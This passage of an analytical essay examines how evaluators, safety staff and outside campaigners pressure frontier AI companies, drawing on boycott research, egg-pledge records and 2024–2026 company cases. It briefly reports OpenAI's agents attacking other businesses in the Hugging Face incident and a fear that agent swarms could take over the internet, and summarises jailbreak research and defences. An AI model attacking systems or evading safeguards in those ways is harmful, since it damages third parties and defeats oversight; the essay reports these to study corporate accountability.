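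Several arrangements would make evaluators less dependent. An evaluator that works with many companies can keep operating if it loses one, and METR has worked with five. No company should sit on an evaluator's board, and no single funder should be able to close it. A contract could limit the company to removing specified kinds of secret from a report and let the evaluator say publicly whether a removal changed what readers would conclude. The strongest protection would be a law that entitles evaluators to access, because a company couldn't then withdraw access after a bad report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

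The evaluator also needs to choose the questions. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, presents outside assessments partly as a way to confirm companies' safety claims. That is worth doing, but it can miss a company's worst problem if the company has made no claims about it.

### When is a low opinion of a company a reason to join it?

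Whether joining a company reduces risk depends first on what the company would do otherwise. Suppose a new model has a fault that would give it a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released. A safety team could repair the fault enough to halve that chance, after which the company would release the model. A careless company would release the unrepaired model with probability 0.9, so the team lowers the expected risk from 9 percent to 5 percent. A careful company would release the unrepaired model with probability 0.2 and otherwise abandon it, so the team raises the expected risk from 2 percent to 5 percent by making the model good enough to release.

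These invented numbers make precise the complaint that safety work helps companies continue. A partial repair does harm if the company would otherwise have stopped, but does good if it would have gone ahead anyway. A repair that halves the risk does more good than harm if the company was more than 50% likely to go ahead without it. For a repair that removes nine-tenths of the risk, the threshold is 10%, so thorough safety work is useful in almost all cases. The example understates the value of helping careful companies, since they would usually repair the fault themselves later, and a rival might release something worse in the meantime.

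It also overstates the team's effect at the careless company, because it assumes that the company always uses the team's repair. If the company did so only a quarter of the time, the team would lower the risk by 1 point instead of 4. Each safety measure does more good at a careless company, but the company will use fewer of them. This is why the earlier payoff model gave engagement a higher value at a committed company, and why the replies from Shah and the Anthropic employee matter so much.

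A low opinion of a company counts in favour of joining it if the company will release its models regardless, if few people there work on misalignment, and if the applicant can do something useful without much cooperation. Monitoring and information security fit that last condition best. The applicant would also need more political skill than most researchers have, enough savings to leave, and a contract that permits criticism afterwards. Few people meet all these conditions, but someone who does may reduce risk more at a company they distrust than at Anthropic.

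A low opinion of a company's leaders counts against joining when the job does good only if they are responsible, as in marketing or improving the models. It also counts against joining when the leaders mainly want a respected name to show to regulators, or would keep a safety team away from the models that matter. Applicants can check some of this before accepting by asking which models the team can examine, whether anyone has used its recent recommendations, and what its former members may say in public. If the company refuses to answer, that is a reason not to join.

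## When does outside pressure change what a company does?

People who turn down a job at a frontier company, or who never wanted one, can still try to make unsafe conduct more damaging to it. A successful campaign has four steps. First, campaigners make a demand. Second, the company expects that refusing will harm its reputation, drive away staff, customers or investors, or lead to a new law. Third, it decides that giving way would do it less harm. Fourth, somebody checks that it does what it agreed to do.

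Any of these steps can fail. The demand "be more responsible" fails because a company can refuse it without admitting that it has. A threat fails if the company expects the public to lose interest. Suppose giving way would cost a company $40 million and a full campaign would cost it $60 million. If the company thinks the campaign has only a 50 percent chance of getting that far, it expects to lose $30 million by refusing, so it refuses. Some leaders also refuse on principle to yield to threats, even when yielding would cost less. A company that gives way in public can still delay, reinterpret its promise or drop it once the campaigners have moved on.

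Whether a company gives in to pressure depends as much on how much it is asked to change as on how serious the threat is. A frontier company can rewrite an employment contract with little sacrifice, but stopping a training run might make it fall behind its competitors. We should therefore expect campaigns to win many small concessions before they win a pause.

### Bargaining with a firm directly

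The economist David Baron gave the name "private politics" to campaigns that pressure a firm directly instead of going through a legislature or court. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, Baron (2001) argued that activists have influence because the public might support them. He also distinguished three reasons a firm might behave better: it expects to profit, its leaders are altruistic, or activists have threatened it. The firm's conduct may look the same to an outsider in all three cases until the profit or the threat goes away.

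Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned this into a formal model. A campaign consists of a demand, a reward *r* for meeting it and a harm *h* for refusing. The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the firm alone. The harm might be a boycott, demonstrations, trouble with hiring or criticism of individual executives. If π(x₀) is the firm's profit under its current practices and π(x_D) is its profit after meeting the demand, it gives way when

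π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

A firm gives way when the profit it would lose by complying is no greater than the reward activists offer for complying plus the harm they threaten for refusing. Baron and Diermeier call a firm that follows this rule responsive. Other firms are recalcitrant and refuse whatever the reward or harm. Activists don't know which kind they face, so they assign a probability *p* to the firm being responsive.

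Their worked example shows how much the outcome depends on *p*. In the table below, every other quantity, such as the cost to activists of carrying out a threat, equals 1.

| Probability that the firm is responsive | Threatened harm | Improvement demanded | Activists' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

Campaigning against a firm that is four times as likely to give way is worth sixteen times as much to activists, and the campaign is much harsher. This is because activists seldom have to spend resources carrying out a threat against a firm that will probably yield.

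When the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, wanted a car maker to do more about climate change, it picked Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had a single prominent brand that was easier to damage, and its chairman, Bill Ford, was thought to sympathise with environmental causes. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) later found, using data on boycotts, that firms that cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to become targets. So protesters may be acting strategically, rather than out of confusion or spite, when they gather outside Anthropic, which talks more about safety than its rivals do.

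But the same logic gives a responsive firm a reason to hide its responsiveness. Baron and Diermeier show that such a firm may fight lawsuits and oppose regulation, as an unresponsive firm would, to deter activists. This makes it harder to judge an AI company by its lobbying, because a company that opposes regulation might still give way under pressure.

A firm may also improve before anyone threatens it. In the worked example, activists would accept less than half of what they would have demanded in a campaign, because they save the cost of running one. But the firm will agree only if it trusts them to leave it alone afterwards. Otherwise it waits, because any voluntary improvement would become the starting point for the next demand. Even a group that keeps its word cannot stop other groups from campaigning. This is a problem in AI, where groups that want a complete halt have no reason to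 spare a company because it has published a better safety report.

Campaigners can also put pressure on a firm through its customers. The Rainforest Action Network wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, but few people had heard of Boise Cascade. So the group targeted Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's, which bought timber or paper products and had brands to protect. Lowe's agreed before the group ran any advertisements. Boise Cascade, facing the loss of part of its market, agreed too. Frontier AI companies sell to banks, hospitals and governments, so campaigners could ask those customers to write safety terms into their contracts.

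A bigger problem is how long a campaign can take. The network expected one to last three to five years and cost about $1 million a year. When it campaigned against the financing of destructive projects, Citigroup held out for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately. Frontier companies release new models every few months, so a three-year campaign could easily end after the decision it was meant to influence.

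Baron and Diermeier also consider a firm that fights back, for instance by reassuring its staff and customers. The campaign's chance of success is θh ÷ (θh + f), where θ is the public's sympathy for the cause, h is the harm the campaign threatens, and f is the effort the firm puts into fighting. In the simplest case, where each unit of effort costs the firm the same, more public sympathy improves the campaign's odds, but threatening more harm does not, because the firm fights proportionately harder. If AI companies behave similarly, campaigners gain more from persuading the public that the danger is real than from threatening more harm.

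### Which boycotts win?

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined American boycotts that major national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and the effect was larger if the company's reputation had already fallen. According to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 firms conceded, and a previous fall in sales made no significant difference.

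King later studied how boycotts affect share prices. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes 133 boycotts against 177 firms. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. The typical target's share price fell by half a percent after the boycott was announced and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. Boycotts of highly ranked firms attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and King thought the highly ranked firms were better off conceding early.

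Lost sales seem to matter much less. King said in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* in 2017 that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue, partly because shoppers tend to stick to their habits and partly because the boycotters may never have been customers. The accounting researcher Danye Wang later checked this using card payments and foot traffic at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. She found that consumer pressure rarely works and that investors, suppliers and regulators may have much more power, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*.

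These success rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's samples include only boycotts that newspapers covered. Some of the link between media attention and success may also exist because reporters are drawn to campaigns with a serious complaint or a good chance of winning. By 2017 King wondered whether controversies had become so frequent that a company could wait for attention to move to the next one.

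The part about reputation should apply fairly well to frontier AI companies, because they need researchers who could work elsewhere and need officials to believe their safety claims. King's results also suggest that OpenAI should have been easier to influence after the Hugging Face break-in than before it. The share-price effect applies less well, because a private company has no daily share price, though Anthropic has had one since November 2026. The demands differ most. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow/PUSH Coalition threatened Toyota with a boycott in 2001, it wanted the company to withdraw an offensive advertisement, which is a much smaller demand than asking an AI company to stop developing AI.

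### More talk about good deeds

A boycotted firm can also draw attention away from the complaint by publicising its good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases in which firms advertised good works such as disaster relief, diversity programmes and support for the arts. They compared 221 boycotted firms with 221 others of similar size and reputation that had issued similar numbers of such releases beforehand.

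Boycotted firms put out an average of 2.42 such releases in the six months before a boycott and 3.37 in the six months after, while the comparison firms went from 2.61 to about 2.4. After adjusting for each firm's other press releases, McDonnell and King found that the boycotted firms made about 58 percent more claims than expected from the comparison firms' trend. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott was associated with about 12 percent more claims.

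None of the releases mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than the earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger. The firms seem to have diluted the bad news with a greater volume of ordinary good news.

A firm can issue more press releases while also giving way, so this is not evidence that boycotts achieve nothing else. But it is a useful warning about frontier AI companies, which have plenty to publicise in the same way. A company criticised for releasing a model too early can announce research grants, a new advisory council or a paper on interpretability. All of these may be worthwhile, but if they do little to reduce the risk in question, presenting them as an answer is safetywashing, the AI equivalent of greenwashing. Campaigners can guard against it by stating in advance what would meet their demand.

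### Did food companies keep their promises about eggs?

Campaigners who pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens have kept unusually good records of the results. According to a 2025 count by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covers 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*).

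That record is much better than a cynic would predict, but it somewhat overstates how well the companies did. The alliance ran many of the campaigns, so it has an interest in their success. According to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*, the count covers only pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how companies did on those due in 2025. It also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket. Only 45.7 percent of American laying hens were cage-free at the time.

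A separate tracker, EggTrack, measures companies' progress. Its latest results, reported in Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*, cover 852 commitments at 602 businesses. The average company that reported its progress was 85 percent of the way to its goal, and the average in the United Kingdom was 97 percent. Yet only 31 of the 49 British companies had finished, because many still used caged eggs as an ingredient or in liquid form. Some companies openly weaken their commitments. Radisson Hotels promised in 2019 to be cage-free by 2025 and then removed the deadline, according to Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*.

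Outside pressure may not be the only cause of these changes. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that a rise in pledges doesn't prove that campaigns caused it. The European Union banned the old battery cages from 2012, and ten American states have banned cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs. A company that sells in those states would have had to change some of its supply even without a campaign.

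The cage-free egg pledges had several features that promises about AI usually lack. Each had a date and a measurable target. These eggs were already on sale at a price most companies could afford, and a company that switched did not fall behind permanently. The campaigners also employed people to follow up for years. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power included a number but no reporting. Anthropic promised to pause, but it would have had no substitute product to sell in the meantime. The egg campaigns are therefore good evidence that outside pressure can secure an affordable, measurable change, but not that it can secure an expensive one.

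### OpenAI gives way twice

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise it and losing equity they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign. Former employees wanted the company to withdraw the threat and release those who had signed. Within about a week OpenAI told them it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, but Vox soon published company documents he had signed that allowed such cancellations.

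Publicity probably caused this retreat. OpenAI could have dropped the terms at any time in the preceding years, but it did so days after the story appeared. Its lawyers may have doubted that the terms would hold up in court, which could have led to the same result more slowly. Publicity was also an unusually strong threat because current employees were reading about what might happen to their own pay. Former employees gained a real freedom, confirmed in letters, while the company gave up very little.

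Campaigners against OpenAI's proposed restructuring asked for much more. A non-profit controlled the company, and in December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control so it could raise money more easily. Former employees, Nobel laureates and a coalition of Californian charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Elon Musk, a co-founder who by then ran a competitor, was already suing OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

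The attorneys general had legal power over the charity's assets and could have held up the whole transaction. It makes more sense to see them as the means by which the pressure worked than as a rival explanation, because campaigners had supplied them with arguments and public support. The Rainforest Action Network similarly put pressure on Boise Cascade through retailers.

It is harder to say how much OpenAI conceded. When it completed the restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the authority to stop a release. But investors got rid of the cap on their returns, and the non-profit's stake came to about 26 percent. The boards of the non-profit and the company had almost the same members. The formal powers are a substantive change from the original proposal, but they will reduce risk only if those directors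 are willing to use them against a company they also run.

### A late safety report from Google

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about how it tested its models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first, rather thin safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. They asked it to publish safety reports on release, to treat a model as released once the public could use it, and to name the outside bodies that had tested it.

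Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It did not accept the parliamentarians' definition or admit fault. But when Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a report under its safety framework with the model. This looks like the change the letter had asked for.

The letter may have helped, but the law was moving in the same direction. Google had signed the European Union's code of practice in the summer, and California enacted SB 53 in September. A company preparing for both would have had to produce such documents sooner, whatever the parliamentarians wrote. Besides, the change is in when Google reports, which is little evidence of how well it tests. The campaign was cleverest in choosing a complaint that anyone could check by comparing two dates. Google therefore had to argue about the meaning of "release" instead of denying the delay.

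### Asking companies to stop

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michael Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Trazzi made the smaller request that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did the same. Neither company changed course during the strikes.

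Trazzi later helped organise a protest march through San Francisco in March 2026. A couple of hundred people walked between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to make a similar request of each chief executive. By then Hassabis had told an interviewer that he would support a pause if everyone else joined in. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made their own conditional statements.

The protesters got a good part of what they asked for, at least on paper, but they probably deserve little of the credit. Hassabis spoke four months after the strike, in answer to a journalist's question. The other companies faced the employees' letter in July, and then the news that their own agents had attacked other businesses. Either the letter or the news would explain a change of tone better than a march that most people never heard about.

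The companies could also agree without changing anything yet, since none of them has to act until its rivals stop too. The statements may still be useful, because a government that tries to arrange a pause can hold the companies to them. They would be more useful if each company said what evidence of its rivals' compliance it would accept, which would at least leave it fewer grounds for refusing later. It is a separate question whether hunger strikes make gentler critics look more reasonable or discredit them by association.

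### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026, urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a pro-Trump political committee, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as Anthropic was losing its own contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use. The organisers claimed well over a million supporters, but people who pledged to cancel may not have done so.

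OpenAI amended the Pentagon agreement within days, adding language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy. The boycotters plausibly contributed to the change, because they turned a complicated contract dispute into a simple public issue and made Anthropic's app the obvious alternative. But OpenAI's own employees and civil liberties groups were also protesting. The boycott won nothing comparable on its original complaints about donations and immigration.

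This is close to what King would predict. The boycott mattered as part of a large, damaging news story, and OpenAI responded on the issue that was hurting its reputation most. Outsiders could read the new language OpenAI chose to publish, but they could not read the full contract or watch the Pentagon use the model.

The campaign offers a rather discouraging lesson for people worried about alignment. It grew because millions of people already had opinions about Trump, surveillance and war. No such audience exists yet for the complaint that a company lacks adequate methods for overseeing systems more capable than people. The boycott also mainly benefited Anthropic, so it moved customers from one frontier company to another without slowing either down.

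### Do jailbreaks make companies improve their defences?

People in AI safety often claim that outsiders have improved security by breaking it, and there is some truth to this. In 2023 Zico Kolter and his colleagues found strings of apparent gibberish that made several companies' chatbots answer harmful questions. They were implicitly demanding that the companies stop their models from doing this. The companies quickly blocked the published strings, but that fix was mostly cosmetic, since the same method could produce new ones.

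More substantial defences followed, including classifiers that Anthropic described in early 2025. These are separate models that inspect what goes into and comes out of its chatbot, and in Anthropic's own tests they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and a few people got through. The UK AI Security Institute, a more independent source, reported in December 2025 that its testers had broken every system they tried, but that finding a general jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

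The defences did improve, at least at some companies, but it is less clear that embarrassment was the reason. The institute found that protection varied by type of misuse and was strongest against biological weapons. Anthropic's safety framework required better safeguards in that area before the company could release more capable models. If bad publicity had been the main cause, we might expect companies to have worked as hard on jailbreaks that were merely embarrassing. Another possible reason for the improvement is that business customers dislike chatbots that strangers can hijack.

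Outside attackers probably influenced the companies by showing which defences failed, rather than by frightening them. Nobody could dismiss a working attack as a matter of opinion. Companies also cooperated in much of this work by paying rewards for new jailbreaks, so it is evidence for cooperation about as much as for pressure.

### What can outsiders check?

Whether a concession lasts depends heavily on whether anybody can see the company breaking it.

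| Demand | How outsiders can check | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release former staff from a ban on criticism | Ask former staff for their letters | Informal pressure, or a new clause for current staff |
| Preserve a non-profit's control | Read legal filings | Whether directors would ever use their powers |
| Publish a safety report at release | Compare the dates | Weak tests, and models that only staff can use |
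| Resist jailbreaks | Attack the public model | Attacks that nobody has tried |
| Give safety a share of computing power | Read the company's figures, if it publishes any | Product work that the company counts as safety |
| Pause a training run | Rely on staff, embedded assessors or monitoring of chips | A similar run under another name |

The demands near the top are easier to enforce, but those near the bottom address most of the danger. Campaigners who ask only for what they can check may therefore push a company to put its effort into paperwork. They can reduce this risk by asking for changes that make other things easier to check. For example, anyone can see whether OpenAI has given METR the right to publish without OpenAI's approval. With that right, METR could report on how OpenAI monitors a training run, which hardly anyone outside the company can see. Asking for regular figures on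 how much computing power goes to safety would work similarly.

### Does pressure work on a company that does not care?

A responsive firm, in Baron and Diermeier's sense, gives way because refusing would hurt it more than complying, so a company can be responsive even if it cares only about money. Sincere beliefs can make a company recalcitrant. If Anthropic's leaders think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, they may see a demand to stop as a demand to make things worse, and losing customers would not change their minds.

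xAI is the best test, since few people would call its alignment programme committed. In early 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final version within three months. It missed the deadline, to public criticism from the watchdog group the Midas Project, and published the framework in August. As the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found, the company still had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Critics had got a document out of xAI, with little sign of a change in practice behind it.

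In January 2026, xAI faced a much greater threat. People were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. xAI first limited image generation on its social network to paying subscribers, but few people were satisfied. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. Within days, the company announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Anyone could test the new restrictions, and journalists found gaps in them, so the company could not simply declare the matter closed.

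Ordinary criticism had done little to change xAI's conduct, but governments that could fine or block it got a response within two weeks. The harm was also vivid and easy to remedy, and people understood why it mattered without an expert's explanation. Few of these conditions hold for the risk that a future model will deceive its overseers.

A committed company can give way under much weaker pressure, because some of its own staff already agree with the critics and can use the criticism in internal arguments. This is roughly why the payoff model valued pressure at 7 for a committed company and 2 for an uncommitted one. If the demand is affordable and a regulator could enforce it, 2 looks too low for an uncommitted company, and a value nearer the alternative of 5 seems reasonable. If the demand is that one company pause on its own, 7 looks too high even for a committed company, since none of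 these campaigns has won such a pause. Someone deciding whether to campaign should therefore choose the demand before consulting the model. The same person could rightly choose pressure to get a safety report published and government action to get a training run stopped.

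## Do cooperation and pressure help or hinder each other?

Campaigners and safety staff often try to influence the same few managers. An alignment researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing has a stronger case if a bad release would lead to a hearing in Congress. Campaigners need to know what to ask for, and sometimes only people with access to the company can tell them. Each side can also help the other without meaning to. A manager who finds PauseAI's demand for a complete halt absurd may consider METR's request to read a model's reasoning modest.

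Cooperation and pressure can just as easily hinder each other. A company under attack may decide that giving outsiders access is too risky and stop showing them unreleased models. It may also start treating critics as legal opponents. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas to more non-profits than people had realised. Managers may suspect their own safety staff of siding with the campaigners. If an evaluator joins a campaign, the company has an excuse to deny it access, and readers have a reason to discount its findings.

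### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

A movement's radical groups can help or harm its moderate ones, which is known as the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he concluded that radical action had increased support for the moderates. But donors in those years were also reacting to murders, television coverage and new laws. Cause and effect can also run the other way, because a group may turn to radical tactics after a moderate rival has begun to win the public's attention.

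Experiments avoid that problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked offices and threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

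In the first experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had not. In the second, on climate groups, the averages were 73.2 and 69.3 on a different scale. Both gaps are about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If a random person who had read about the radical tactics were compared with one who had not, the first would be more supportive only about 54% of the time. In the first experiment, the tactics also reduced support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain.

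In the first experiment, radical aims by themselves made no clear difference to support for the moderates. PauseAI is radical mainly in what it demands, so if the result also holds for AI, a peaceful march for a complete halt does little to make other groups look reasonable.

Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may favour a positive result, because participants read about one group right after the other, while the contrast was fresh in their minds.

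Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil spent a week in November 2022 blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Chance alone would seldom produce links this strong (p = 0.004 and 0.007), but p-values don't measure the size of the effect. The links might also have arisen because some people started following climate news more closely that fortnight and became more aware of both groups.

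A much larger experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no such benefit. It showed a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, with larger falls for more extreme actions. The moderate group did not gain. Nylund's two smaller studies, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), fall in between, as people disliked the disruptive activists but thought no worse of the wider movement.

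The studies all find that radicals lose support for themselves, but their findings differ on how radicals affect support for everyone else. It seems safest to expect a small effect on moderates, which could be positive or negative.

These researchers all measured public opinion or donations, not whether a company would work with a moderate group. Baron, Neale and Rao studied that question in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016), using a formal model in which a radical group threatens a firm and a moderate group is willing to work with it. In the model, the firm has more reason to work with the moderates if doing so reduces the harm the radicals can do.

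A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose a radical campaign would cost a company *H*, an agreement with a moderate group would remove a share *a* of that harm, and keeping the agreement would cost *c*. The company signs if

aH ≥ c

If a campaign would cost a company $30 million, an agreement that halves that harm saves it $15 million. The company will refuse to sign if keeping the agreement costs $20 million. If radicals can raise the threatened harm to $60 million, the agreement saves $30 million and the company signs. But if the radicals also denounce the agreement as a sell-out and the public believes them, *a*, the share of the harm that the agreement prevents, might fall to 0.2. The agreement would then save only $12 million, and the company would refuse again. Radicals therefore help moderates by increasing the threatened harm, *H*, and hurt them by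 reducing *a*.

The second effect may be especially strong in AI, where groups that want a complete halt will not call off a campaign in return for a smaller concession.

Radicals can also hurt moderates if opponents convince people the two are the same. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House already dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "doomerism", according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. If a few activists turned to violence, companies could more easily apply that label to people who only want better tests.

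### The summer of 2026

The events of July to September 2026 are the best case for studying how insiders and outsiders affect each other. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the frontier companies published a letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier". According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the employees wanted the means to slow automated AI development later but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

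The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Nearly a quarter therefore signed anonymously, although Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed the request openly.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter the same day. In its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, although the chief scientist of its superintelligence lab had signed. Endorsement required fairly little of the companies, because the employees were asking for action from the government rather than from their employers.

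The letter may have done more for the employees. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left to start another company, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that people know something and know that everyone else knows it. A worried researcher has good reason to keep quiet if she thinks she is alone, but less reason once she sees that more than a thousand colleagues have signed.

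Six weeks later, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. "Jacob took the group chat public," one employee wrote, according to The Irish Times. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then publicly voiced their own fears, and staff urged executives to pause development. Coxon may have acted as a radical flank inside the industry. His resignation and his accusation that both companies were gambling with people's lives made colleagues who said similar things but stayed in their jobs look moderate by comparison.

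That Thursday Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees act together to hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin asked those who stayed to think about how to use their leverage. A group like this could give worried employees an alternative to resigning one by one. Its success will be hard to judge from outside because much of its work will probably happen in private.

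On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack, which made him fear that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but believed even one or two extra years would now be very useful.

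His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. But Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would do little about accidents like the Hugging Face attack, which came from agents OpenAI was testing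 internally.

Some campaigners accepted the warning without trusting the people who gave it. Two days after the essay, Fight for the Future published *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). This is a sensible way for outsiders to respond when executives start to agree with them, because campaigners can quote Amodei on the danger without leaving the remedy to him.

### What have the companies done since?

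Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR employees the promised access. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

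OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. The clearest comparison is with Apollo Research, whose terms Mowshowitz reproduces.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Tools and systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
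| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Publishing | Without approval, apart from limited categories of redaction | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish something it learnt from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protection is useful because it stops OpenAI from withholding an awkward statement without readers knowing.

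METR also has unusual access at Anthropic, as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Between Altman's promise and these agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation and, with other companies, on keeping models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang had coined "pacing" in the sense used in the July letter. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says it told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that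 she had opened an executive's email, using access she had once needed for work and could not get the IT staff to remove.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had each broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, but it did not say publicly what the breach was.

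Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI seldom enforces against others. To find out, someone would have to compare their cases with similar breaches by staff who had not criticised the company.
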